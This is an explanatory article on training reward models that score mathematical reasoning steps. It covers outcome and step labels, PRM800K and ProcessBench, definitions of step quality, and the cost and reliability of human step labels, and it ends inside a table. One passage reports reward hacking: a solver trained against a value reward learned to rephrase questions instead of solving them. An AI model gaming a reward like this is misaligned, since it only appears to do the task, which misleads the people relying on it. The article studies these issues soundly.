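# Training reward models to score reasoning steps in mathematics, and the cost of human step labels

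## Chains of thought, reward models and the two kinds of label

A language model working on a mathematical problem usually writes out several steps before it gives an answer. Researchers call these steps a chain of thought. A reward model is another model that scores such solutions. Some reward models give the whole solution a single score. Others score each step, which is more informative because a solution can be correct for four lines and wrong from the fifth. The direct way to teach a model to score steps is to have people label each step in many solutions. This takes skilled readers and a lot of time, so much research has looked for ways to get step scores from labels that are easier to collect, most often a single label per solution that records whether the final answer was right.

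Writing out its steps helps a model reach the right answer. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), a model of 6 billion parameters trained on grade-school word problems solved 20.6% of them when it wrote its steps, but 5.2% when it was trained to output the answer alone. However, a longer chain has more steps where the model can make a mistake, and *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) points out that one logical error can derail everything after it.

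The solver (also called the generator or the policy) is the model that writes the solutions. It samples its output randomly, so a hundred runs on the same problem can give a hundred different chains, some right and some wrong. A reward model scores the chains so that they can be sorted. It is normally also a language model, adapted to output a number, typically a probability of correctness, instead of the next word.

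Reward models have two main uses. The simpler is to sample many solutions from an unchanged solver and use the scores to choose one. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the solver's solutions and training makes solutions like the high-scoring ones more probable. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did this by repeatedly sampling 96 solutions to each problem and training the solver to imitate the one with the highest score. In both uses, the result is only as reliable as the reward model, which depends on the labels it learns from.

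### What the labels record

Take a small problem. A shop has 3 boxes of 12 pens. It gives away 6 pens and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. What is its income? The answer is 60 dollars, and a solver might write any of these:

- Solution A: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 30, then 30 × 2 = 60.
- Solution B: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 32, then 32 × 2 = 64.
- Solution C: 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 6 = 20, then 20 × 3 = 60.

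Solution A is correct throughout. Solution B makes a subtraction error and reaches the wrong answer. Solution C also makes a subtraction error, but then uses a price of 3 dollars instead of 2, and the two errors cancel to give the correct answer.

An outcome label is one mark for a whole solution, recording whether its final answer is correct. A step label is a mark on a single step. It isn't obvious how to mark the last line of B, because 32 × 2 is 64 but the 32 should not be there. Uesato and colleagues treated every step from the first major mistake onward as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues stopped marking at the first incorrect step. Under either rule, the position of the first error determines all the marks, and some datasets store only a first-error label, which gives the first wrong step or records that there is none.

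| Solution | Results of the steps | Outcome label | Step labels | First-error label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36, 30, 60 | correct | correct, correct, correct | none |
| B | 36, 32, 64 | incorrect | correct, incorrect, incorrect | step 2 |
| C | 36, 20, 60 | correct | correct, incorrect, incorrect | step 2 |

Outcome labels group C with A, while step labels group it with B. A solution like C, which reaches the correct answer through incorrect reasoning, is a false positive solution. The trace error rate is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. For the three pen solutions it is one in two, since B's final answer is wrong and B is therefore not counted. Real rates depend heavily on problem difficulty. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check solutions by twelve open models and found errors in 3.5% of the correct-answer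 solutions to grade-school problems, against 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

A program can assign outcome labels once someone has written down the correct answer to each problem, by comparing that answer with the one the solver gives. Every answer in the problems Uesato and colleagues used was an integer, so an exact string match was enough. Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems, which gave them about 750,000 labelled solutions that nobody had to read. Uesato and colleagues had no program that could reliably check the intermediate steps of a solution written in ordinary language, so their step labels came from people who read each solution and marked where it went wrong.

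### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns only from outcome labels. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, whatever labels it learned from. The PRMs in the early papers learned from human step labels, and some writers still use the name as if it implied human labels, but many later PRMs were trained without any.

It would be natural to suppose that an ORM outputs nothing until the solution is finished. In practice it usually outputs a number all the way through. Call the problem together with the steps written so far a prefix. Both kinds of model can read a prefix ending at step *t* and output a score *r* between 0 and 1, and both can learn by minimising the same loss, summed over the steps:

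loss = −[*y* log *r* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *r*)]

Here *y* is the target, 1 or 0, and the loss is small when *r* is close to *y*. (Cobbe and colleagues used the squared difference between score and target, and found that switching to this loss made a negligible difference.) The two models differ in where *y* comes from. For an ORM, every prefix of a solution gets the outcome label of the whole solution. The targets for B are therefore 0, 0, 0, although its first line is correct, and the targets for C are 1, 1, 1, although two of its three lines are wrong. For a PRM trained on step labels with the rule of Uesato and colleagues, the targets for both solutions are 1, 0, 0.

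Cobbe and colleagues compared two versions of an ORM, which they call a verifier. One made a single prediction per solution, and the other made a prediction after every token, the fragment of text that a language model handles as a unit. The token-level version learned more slowly but ended up better, even though its extra targets added no information to the single label at the end of the solution. They hypothesise that predicting at every token pushes the model to judge the reasoning throughout rather than memorise final answers.

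### Three papers and two problem sets

This line of work began in 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained verifiers on final answers and showed that a 6-billion-parameter solver with a verifier slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter solver without one. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of outcome labels with human step labels and found similar rates of final-answer error. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison on harder problems with far more human labels, and the step labels gave clearly better results. They released their labels, about 800,000 in total, as a dataset called PRM800K, which later work has used heavily.

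The first two papers used GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 word problems that Cobbe and colleagues had people write. Like the pen problem, these take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Lightman and colleagues used MATH, a set of competition problems with 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing. They moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500, now widely known as MATH-500.

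Neither GSM8K nor MATH is hard for current models. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, estimate that language models took about three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, and they date near-perfect accuracy on MATH to OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MATH-500 score. Percentages from the early papers are therefore useful for comparing one kind of label with another under the same conditions, but are of little use for judging what models can do today.

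Outcome labels also can't distinguish between models once a benchmark is saturated, meaning that every model gets every answer right. The written solutions still can, to some extent. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model compared pairs of correct solutions by different models. Averaged over mathematics, science, coding and cybersecurity, predictions of ability on harder problems from these comparisons had about a fifth of the error of predictions from the saturated scores alone. This is encouraging evidence for reading the working, but it doesn't prove that doing so always helps, since the method was less dependable in mathematics and science than in the other two fields.

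### Choosing among samples

The usual way to use a reward model without changing the solver is best-of-N: sample N solutions and keep the one with the highest score. Majority voting needs no reward model. It takes the final answer that occurs most often among the samples and returns, at random, one of the solutions that reached it. Reward-weighted voting combines the two. Each solution votes for its own final answer with a weight equal to its score, so that the total for an answer *f* is

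*W*(*f*) = sum of the scores of all samples that end in *f*

and the procedure picks the answer with the largest total, then returns the highest-scoring solution among those that reached it.

The three methods can disagree. Suppose the solver produces six solutions to the pen problem, with invented scores. A and C both end at 60 and score 0.80 and 0.50. Three solutions contain B's error in different wording, end at 64, and score 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. The sixth leaves out the pens the shop gave away and computes 36 × 2 = 72, but scores 0.85 because the reward model misses the omission. Best-of-N returns 72. Majority voting returns 64, which has three votes, against two for 60 and one for 72. Reward-weighted voting totals 1.30 for 60, 0.85 for 72 and 0.80 for 64, so it returns solution A, with the answer 60.

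In real experiments the differences are smaller. Uesato and colleagues found that reward-weighted voting cut final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with taking the top-scoring sample, while Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from it with their PRM. Cobbe and colleagues let only the top-ranked solutions vote, and got the best results with the top three to five of 100 samples and roughly the top 30 of 3,200. All forms of voting need final answers that a program can compare, so voting can't be used for tasks such as writing a proof.

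Drawing more samples in best-of-N raises the chance that one of them is wrong but still scores well, like the solution ending in 72. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier of Cobbe and colleagues, performance rose until about 400 samples per problem and then began to fall.

Best-of-N is also the most common test of a reward model. Researchers count how often the solution the model chooses has the right final answer. This test is convenient, but a reward model that chose solution C would pass it. A good best-of-N result therefore shows that the scores track correct answers, but doesn't by itself show that they track correct steps.

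### From step scores to one score

Ranking whole solutions with a PRM requires combining its step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues compared two ways to do this. One is to multiply the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct. The other is to take the lowest score, on the view that a solution is as good as its worst step.

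Suppose a PRM gives solution A the scores 0.98, 0.95 and 0.97, and solution B the scores 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60. The product is 0.90 for A and 0.06 for B, and the minimum is 0.95 for A and 0.10 for B, so both rules rank A well above B. The rules can disagree when solutions differ in length. A ten-step solution with 0.95 at every step has a product of only 0.60, so it ranks below a three-step solution with scores of 0.99, 0.70 and 0.99, whose product is 0.69. Using the minimum reverses the order, at 0.95 against 0.70. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions.

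A process reward model (PRM) scores each step, and the score for the whole solution can be either the product of the step scores or their minimum. "Let's Verify Step by Step" tested both and found little difference. Choosing among 1,860 samples per problem, the PRM found a correct answer to 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, a gap of three problems in 500. Those results counted steps labeled neutral as good. When neutral steps were counted as bad, the minimum came out slightly ahead, 77.8% to 77.4%. An outcome reward model (ORM) doesn't need a rule for combining scores, because its score at the final token already covers the whole solution. Strictly, a PRM doesn't need one either if each step score estimates whether all the steps so far are correct. Multiplying those scores would count a doubt about an early step several times.

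### The ProcessBench F1 score

The ProcessBench dataset tests whether a model can recognise bad steps. It contains 3,400 solutions in which human experts have marked the first error, if any. The model must name the first wrong step or declare the solution free of error. A PRM gives each step a score, so it needs a cut-off to do this. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses 0.5 and takes the first step that scores below it as the predicted error. With the scores given above for solution B, this method correctly predicts step 2. A PRM that flagged only step 3 would get no credit, even if it gave the solution as a whole a low score. Solution C counts as flawed in this test, despite its correct answer.

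A plain percentage of right predictions could mislead, since a model that flags nothing would get every flawless solution right. ProcessBench therefore computes two accuracies, *a* on flawed solutions and *b* on flawless ones, and combines them by their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*)

In classification, F1 combines precision and recall, but here it is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM trained without human step labels, located the first error in 32.4% of the flawed GSM8K solutions and passed 91.7% of the flawless ones. Its F1 is 2 × 32.4 × 91.7 / (32.4 + 91.7) = 47.9, well below the ordinary average of 62, because the harmonic mean stays closer to the lower figure. Zheng and colleagues also prompted a general mathematical model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, to look for errors in the same solutions. It passed every flawless solution but located the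 first error in only 15.5% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 26.8. A model that passed every solution would score zero. ProcessBench has four parts, drawn from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, and papers usually quote the average of the four F1 scores.

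## What makes a reasoning step good

Papers on process reward models (PRMs) define a step's score in at least four ways, and often call them all correctness. These definitions give the same score to most steps of a short, ordinary solution. They differ on steps that are true but pointless, or wrong but later corrected, so a PRM trained on one definition can score poorly on a test that uses another.

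### Validity, correctness so far, value and progress

Number the steps of a solution 1 to *T*, and write prefix(*t*) for the problem together with steps 1 to *t*, so that prefix(0) is the problem alone. The score of step *t* can then stand for any of these:

- Validity: whether step *t* follows from prefix(*t* − 1), taking everything in that prefix as true.
- Correctness so far: whether steps 1 to *t* are all valid.
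- Value: V(prefix(*t*)) = P(correct answer | prefix(*t*), solver), the probability that a given solver, continuing from this prefix, reaches the correct answer.
- Progress: V(prefix(*t*)) − V(prefix(*t* − 1)), the change in value across step *t*.

Whether a step is valid and whether the solution is correct so far depend only on the written text and a standard of good reasoning. Value and progress also depend on which solver continues the text. Researchers usually estimate value by having the solver complete the solution several times and counting its successes. In reinforcement learning, the value after a step is called its Q-value, and the progress is called its advantage.

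Here are all four for solution B of the pen problem, with invented values for a solver that answers the problem correctly 80% of the time:

| Step of solution B | Validity | Correctness so far | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | yes | yes | 0.85 | +0.05 |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | no | no | 0.05 | −0.80 |
| 32 × 2 = 64 | yes | no | 0.00 | −0.05 |

The progress scores of a finished solution add up to its final value, 1 or 0, minus V(prefix(0)), because the intermediate values cancel. For solution B, the total is 0 − 0.80 = −0.80. Progress therefore spreads the outcome label over the steps, and for a given solver every solution that ends in the right answer has the same total. This includes solution C, which computes 36 − 6 = 20 and then 20 × 3 = 60. Its last line uses the wrong price but gets the highest progress score in the solution because it raises the value from almost 0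 to 1.

What a step score means also determines how to combine the scores into one. Multiplying them suits probabilities of validity but not values, because each value is already a forecast for the whole solution. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, confirmed this in best-of-N tests. The last step's score worked clearly better than the product or the minimum for PRMs trained on estimated values, while the product and the minimum worked better for PRMs trained on judgments of correctness.

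### Hard cases

The next table rates steps that are good under some of the four meanings but not under others. The entries for value assume that the solver had a good chance of success before the step, except in the row taken from solution B.

| Case | Example | Validity | Correctness so far | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True but useless step | "36 is a perfect square" | yes | yes | high | about 0 |
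| Correct calculation on a wrong earlier number | 32 × 2 = 64 in solution B | yes | no | about 0 | about 0 |
| Wrong step that the solver later notices and repairs | 36 − 6 = 32, from a solver that rechecks its sums | no | no | high | slightly negative |
| Correct claim without justification | "The only roots are 2 and 5", with no working | depends on the standard of proof | depends on the standard of proof | high | positive |
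| Valid step on a path the solver can't finish | turning a geometry problem into equations too long for the solver | yes | yes | low | negative |
| Repeated step | stating again that there are 36 pens | yes | yes | high | about 0 |

No two columns are the same. Only progress distinguishes a useless or repeated step from one that moves the solution forward, but the useless step scores about the same on progress as the multiplication in B that builds on an error. The unjustified claim scores well on both value and progress because a solver given the correct roots can finish the problem without a derivation of them.

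The repaired step and the unfinishable path show how much a step's value depends on the solver. The line 36 − 6 = 32 has a high value for a solver that rechecks its arithmetic and a value near zero for one that doesn't. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to value labels for this reason and argue that correctness is a property of the reasoning itself and shouldn't change with the solver. When they derived labels from completions by seven different solvers, the labels matched human judgments on only 61% to 67% of steps, and the solver with 32 billion parameters did no better than those with 1.5 billion. A stronger solver is less likely to make a later mistake after a correct step, but it is also more likely to reach the right answer after a wrong one.

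### What human labellers look for

Human step labels don't all mean the same thing either. Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first "major mistake" in each solution, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the correct solution. The second condition includes steps that contain no false statement but commit the solution to a path it must abandon. A low-value step isn't necessarily a major mistake, because a valid step may lead to a path that is too hard for the solver even though a correct continuation exists.

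Lightman and colleagues used three labels, positive, negative and neutral, and their paper defines neutral in two different ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is still technically valid. In the appendix on labelling instructions, a neutral step is appropriate in context, reasonable and correct, and contains only computations that are easy to verify. A positive step does all this and also progresses towards the solution, and any other step is negative.

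In Lightman and colleagues' paper, the main text uses the neutral label for doubtful steps, while the appendix uses it for reasonable steps that make no progress. A harmless repetition would therefore be positive under the main text's definition and neutral under the appendix's. A subtly misleading step would be neutral under the main text's definition but could easily be negative under the appendix's. The appendix also treats unjustified claims strictly, making a correct step negative if its computation is hard to check. Lightman and colleagues kept the neutral label so that they could decide later whether to count it as good or bad. The definition matters to anyone who reads the labels in PRM800K as a record of validity, because under the appendix's definition a positive label also records a person's opinion about progress.

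Progress matters in practice because a solver can keep making valid statements indefinitely without solving the problem. Early in the project, labellers judged several candidate next steps at a time, and the solution continued from one of the positive candidates, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in endless runs of neutral steps that were reasonable but made almost no progress.

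### Why labelling usually stops at the first error

In the later and much larger phase of the project, labellers saw complete solutions and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for stopping there. First, it keeps the comparison with outcome labels simple. Both kinds of label indicate that every step of a correct solution is right, and for an incorrect solution the step labels add only the position of the first mistake. Second, it limits the labellers' work. Without an answer key, a person already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking its position takes little extra effort.

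Another reason is that the meaning of a label becomes unclear after an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) adopts the first-error rule because of this ambiguity, and Zhang and colleagues removed all steps after the first error from their training data to avoid confusing the model. Validity and correctness so far give identical labels up to and including the first error and can differ only after it. Ending the labels there avoids the choice between them, but a PRM can't learn from such data which of the two to predict.

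The rule has a tidy mathematical form. Let *r*ₜ be the PRM's probability that step *t* is correct, given that no earlier step is wrong. Gadetsky and colleagues write the probability that the first error is at step *j* as

P(first error at *j*) = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ⱼ₋₁ × (1 − *r*ⱼ)

and the probability of no error as the product of all the *r*ₜ. With the scores 0.98, 0.10 and 0.60 for solution B, the first error is at step 1 with probability 0.02, at step 2 with probability 0.88 and at step 3 with probability 0.04, which leaves 0.06 for a flawless solution. The score of 0.60 for the last step has almost no influence, because the formula uses it only in the unlikely event that step 2 is right.

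### Solutions that correct themselves

All this works well when a solution that goes wrong stays wrong. But models that write long chains of thought often make an error, notice it, and go back. For example, a solver might start like B but then recheck its subtraction. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes two rules for such cases. Under error propagation, a step that builds on an earlier error is also incorrect. Under error cessation, a step that corrects the error, or starts a sound new approach, is correct.

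| Step | Incorrect from the first error on | Validity | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 12 = 36 | correct | correct | correct |
| 36 − 6 = 32 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 32 × 2 = 64 | incorrect | correct | incorrect |
| Checking: 36 − 6 is 30, not 32 | incorrect | correct | correct |
| 30 × 2 = 60 | incorrect | correct | correct |

Marking everything after the first error as incorrect penalises a correction as heavily as the mistake. Stopping at the first error avoids that, but leaves the PRM with no corrections to learn from. Yang and colleagues' rules in effect give another definition of a correct step, as one that is sound and doesn't rest on anything wrong. Applying these rules takes more work than finding the first error, because the labeller has to read to the end and track which steps depend on which.

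Yang and colleagues tested how well existing PRMs handle self-correction. They collected solutions with correct final answers and separated those without any error from those with an error that was later repaired. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the smaller of the Qwen team's two models, judged 98% of the error-free solutions correct and 88% of the repaired ones. Skywork-PRM-7B judged 93% and 59% correct, and Math-Shepherd 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues treat the lower rates for repaired solutions as a loss of accuracy, but the gap partly reflects a different definition of a correct solution. A repaired solution does contain a wrong step, so there is some reason for a PRM trained to find wrong steps to reject it, and ProcessBench would also count it as flawed.

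Best-of-N results are better evidence, because they don't depend on how anyone defines a correct step. Yang and colleagues trained two PRMs on the same solutions, one with labels a reasoning model assigned under the new rules and one with labels based on value. Choosing among 64 samples, the PRM with the new labels picked a correct answer 78.6% of the time, against 76.0% for the PRM with value labels. This favours the new labels, but the experiment changed both the rules and the labelling method, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the rules.

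### Where one step ends and the next begins

However a step score is defined, the text must first be divided into steps. In the early work, the solver did this itself. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to put each step on a new line, using examples of its own correct solutions in that format. For models without such training, researchers usually split the text at line breaks or blank lines. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to validate any method of division, although blank lines in PRM800K often coincide with natural changes of subgoal.

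Blank lines are a poor guide to where a reasoning step ends. *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows a solution in which the words that introduce an equation form one step and the equation forms the next, so neither step gives a judge much to evaluate. Xiong and colleagues instead trained the solver to mark its own steps, using examples that another language model had divided according to three rules: each step has a single purpose, its lines form one continuous argument, and a new step begins when the work enters a new phase. The average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and from 9.9 to 6.8 for one with 7 billion, with no loss of accuracy on MATH-500. The problem is much bigger for long chains of thought. Xiong and colleagues found that splitting at blank lines divides the output of most open reasoning models into more than 150 steps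 of about 30 tokens each.

More recent papers disagree about whether a language model should split solutions into steps. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a model that rewrites a long trace with step markers puts them in different places on different runs and sometimes alters the text. That project switched to splitting at blank lines that follow the end of a sentence. *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026) avoids the risk of altered text by having the model identify the step boundaries without reproducing the trace. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ignores meaning almost entirely and splits at the first line break after a roughly fixed number of tokens. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) requires the solver to write explicit step headings and gives no step reward to a solution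 without them.

How a solution is divided into steps affects the scores. Suppose one step lowers the value by 0.50 and the next, a correction, raises it by 0.50. Scoring them separately reveals both the error and the correction, while merging them into one step hides both because the net change is zero.

Merging can nevertheless help with redundant steps. In *Coarse-to-Fine Process Reward Modeling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2025) found that some solutions had several successive steps that were correct but repeated the same reasoning. They merged neighbouring steps, gave each merged step the label of its last part, and trained PRMs on both the merged and the original steps. Merging pairs of steps raised average best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on the base model and the training loss. Merging four steps at a time was less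 reliable, and with one of the three losses it did worse on MATH-500 than no merging. Under the labelling rule, a merged step that contains an error still counts as correct if its last part is labelled correct. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method doesn't detect redundancy, so it merges useful steps as readily as repetitive ones.

*Stepwise Penalization* handles repetition in the score instead. It rewards a step only if that step makes the model more confident of the correct answer than every earlier step did, so a repeated step gets zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives instructions to keep every repetition, check and hesitation as a separate step when dividing up a solution. That suits a study of how a solver behaves, because the repetitions are part of the behavior being studied.

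### Progress or present correctness

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for scoring progress. They argue that a step score should help the solver reach right answers rather than mainly measure mathematical correctness, and that a solver may have to write trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps before reaching a right answer.

They also argue that value alone is a bad guide for search. In beam search, a program keeps a few partial solutions, extends each with several candidate steps, and keeps only the best-scoring results. Suppose one step takes a prefix from a value of 0.60 to 0.55, while another takes a different prefix from 0.30 to 0.50. Ranking by value favours the step that did harm, because it started from a better position. If the search had to end there, 0.55 would still be the better bet. But a search with room for only a few partial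 solutions can fill up with variations on one promising start and drop the line that was improving. Setlur and colleagues therefore add progress to value and don't replace one with the other:

score of a step = value for the solver + α × progress for the prover

Here α is a weight, and the prover is a second solver used only to measure progress. A very weak prover fails from almost every prefix and a very strong one succeeds from almost every prefix, so with either one, progress is close to zero everywhere. One convenient prover is the original solver with *K* attempts and a checker that keeps a correct attempt if there is one. If the solver succeeds with probability *p*, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A step that raises *p* from 0.20 to 0.50 makes progress of 0.35 for *K* = 4 but only 0.0008 for *K* = 32. In the experiments, *K* = 4 worked best for a solver with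 2 billion parameters, and a solver with 27 billion gained more from a 9-billion-parameter prover than from a copy of itself. Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM. It also needed about an eighth of the computation of beam search guided by value alone. The second comparison is more relevant because the search method is the same.

When Setlur and colleagues used value from a strong prover as a reward in reinforcement learning, the solver learned to rephrase the question and never solved it. The rephrasing scored well because a strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question. Lightman and colleagues saw a similar problem with endless neutral steps, and a measure of progress would have exposed both problems.

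Zhang and colleagues take the opposite position. They distinguish a PRM, which judges whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success, and they argue that a step's correctness is a fact, not a probability. If a correct step is labelled 0.6 because the solver often fails later, the label makes correct steps harder to distinguish from wrong ones. They object to value-based labels, but the objection applies equally to labels based on progress, which is a difference between two such predictions. In their experiments, a PRM trained on human labels had an average ProcessBench F1 of 56.5, compared with 40.1 for one trained on value-based labels for more than three times as many solutions. In best-of-8 selection, the PRM trained on value-based labels did slightly better, scoring 65.9% to the other's 64.9%. The datasets differed in their problems and solvers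 as well as their labels, so the size of the F1 gap isn't due to the definition alone.

Much of the disagreement is about what the score is for. Setlur and colleagues measure success by final answers, and for that purpose a wrong step matters little if the solver reliably repairs it. Zhang and colleagues want to find wrong steps, even in solutions with correct answers, and they can miss a wrong step if it has a high value.

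Progress can still be useful evidence of correctness, since a first error usually makes the value drop. Xiong and colleagues tested this by training judges on different labels and comparing them on ProcessBench. Their plain value label called a step good if at least one of 16 completions from it succeeded, so a step that cut the solver's chances from 90% to 10% could still pass. They also tried a label based on the ratio of the value after the step to the value before it. This raised the average F1 from 53.8 to 60.5 for a 7-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and a label that combined value and progress raised it to 61.9. With a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, or with classifiers that gave no reasoning, the same changes raised F1 by at most two points and sometimes lowered it.

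## Why human labels on reasoning steps are expensive

A program can assign an outcome label by comparing a solution's final answer with the correct one, but a step label needs a person good enough at mathematics to follow the solution and notice a subtle mistake. Researchers then have to check that person's work. The two best-documented labelling projects are those of Uesato and colleagues, who collected about 10,000 step labels on grade-school problems, and Lightman and colleagues, who collected about 800,000 on competition problems.

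### Labelling solutions to grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues chose problems on which the solver's majority vote was wrong, and sampled three solutions to each. This spent their limited budget on difficult problems and still gave them both right and wrong solutions. An annotator saw the problem, the GSM8K reference solution and the solver's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one.

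To qualify, a candidate had to label at least three of four test solutions correctly. The test contained no doubtful cases, because three of the authors had agreed on the first major mistake in each solution. Only 21 of 91 candidates passed, even though a bright middle-school student can solve the problems. This suggests that finding the exact line where someone else went wrong takes more care than getting the answer. The test was also too short to be very strict, since someone who labels half of such solutions correctly has a 31% chance of passing.

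As a further check, the researchers gave 20% of the training problems to two annotators. Four of the 21 annotators agreed with the others on less than 75% of these problems, and manual inspection showed that the four had usually made the error. The researchers discarded everything these four had labelled, which removed 21% of the training data and cut the number of problems from 675 to 530, leaving 1,560 solutions and 9,856 step labels.

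Evaluating the systems took more human reading than labelling the training set. To estimate trace error rates, Uesato and colleagues collected labels on 200 correct-answer solutions from each of ten systems, with two people reading each solution. This required 4,000 readings, compared with about 2,400 for the training set, including duplicates and discarded work. The evaluation labels couldn't be reused for another system, because it would write different solutions.

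### How far annotators agree

After the four annotators' work was gone, the remaining annotators named the same first wrong step 92% of the time on the training problems. On the evaluation solutions, all of which had correct answers, pairs of annotators agreed 87% of the time on whether the whole solution was sound. The two percentages are close, but they hide a big difference, because people can also agree by chance. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for this:

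κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each annotator kept their own mix of labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For the first wrong step, kappa was 0.915. A solution has several steps, so two random choices seldom match, and little of the agreement was due to chance. For whether solutions with correct answers were sound, kappa was only 0.34. Given the observed agreement of 0.87, this implies a chance agreement of about 0.80, which is how often two people would agree if each called about nine in ten solutions sound at random.

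The next table shows what these figures mean for 1,000 correct-answer solutions, assuming that both annotators find fault equally often.

| | Second annotator: sound | Second annotator: flawed |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: sound | 824 | 65 |
| First annotator: flawed | 65 | 46 |

The first annotator marked 111 solutions as flawed, and the second agreed on only 46 of them (41%). Kappa tends to be low when one label is rare, so the kappa of 0.34 partly reflects the small number of flawed solutions. But the 41% agreement still makes it hard to know which solutions are flawed.

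The gap in agreement matters because human labels are most needed for correct-answer solutions, where only reading the steps can reveal a false positive. Uesato and colleagues say the gap arises because mistakes in wrong-answer solutions are often fairly clear-cut, while those in correct-answer solutions can be more subtle. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since they measured the higher kappa on the same duplicated problems they had used to remove unreliable annotators. They expect this bias to be small because most annotators were either clearly reliable or clearly not.

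Disagreement between annotators also limits what the trace error rate can measure. One of the best systems had a trace error rate of 3.4%, averaged over annotators. The rate is 0.0% if a solution counts as flawed only when both annotators find a mistake, and 6.8% if one annotator is enough. Several other systems had averages between 3.5% and 4.4% with similar ranges, so the labels aren't enough to tell which of these systems reasoned best.

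Some disagreements over labels have little to do with mathematical skill. In one published example, an annotator marked a solution as flawed because of a blank line before the final answer, though the researchers would have passed it. In another, the flagged step correctly worked out that 60 cookies at 10 cents each cost 6 dollars, but included a calculator note that gave the result as 6.000000000000001. Longer instructions could settle cases like these, but annotators would have more rules to learn, and nobody can list every odd case.

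### Why annotators stopped writing corrections

Uesato and colleagues at first asked annotators to mark where the mistake was and to write a corrected version of the wrong step, which would have been a useful example of what the solver should have written. They dropped the corrections because they couldn't explain the task precisely enough.

One difficulty was that annotators could state a result before the calculation that produced it. An annotator correcting solution B of the pen problem might write "There are 30 pens left, because 36 − 6 = 30". A human reader can follow this, but a language model writes from left to right and would have to produce the 30 before doing the subtraction.

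Annotators also stayed too close to the reference solution. Suppose the reference subtracts the 6 free pens first, but the solver prices all 36 pens at 72 dollars in total and then wrongly subtracts 6 to get 66. The right correction is 72 − 12 = 60, since the free pens would have sold for 12 dollars. An annotator following the reference might write 36 − 6 = 30 instead, which is true but doesn't continue the solver's approach.

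Corrections were also hard to check. Two annotators who mark the same step clearly agree, but two who write different corrections may both be right, so the researchers had no easy way to calculate agreement or find annotators who did poor work.

### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. For training, they dropped the labels used for quality control and those on solutions the labeller could not finish. This left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, so about a quarter of the labels were not used to train the reward model.

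They collected the labels in two phases, which differed in what a labeller saw and in which solutions the researchers chose.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the labeller judged | several alternatives for each next step | a complete solution, up to its first negative step |
| When every option was wrong | the labeller could write a step | the task ended |
| Share of PRM800K | about 5% | about 95% |
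| Solutions ending in a correct answer | 85.1% | 13.2% |
| Steps that were correct | 58.6% | 74.1% |

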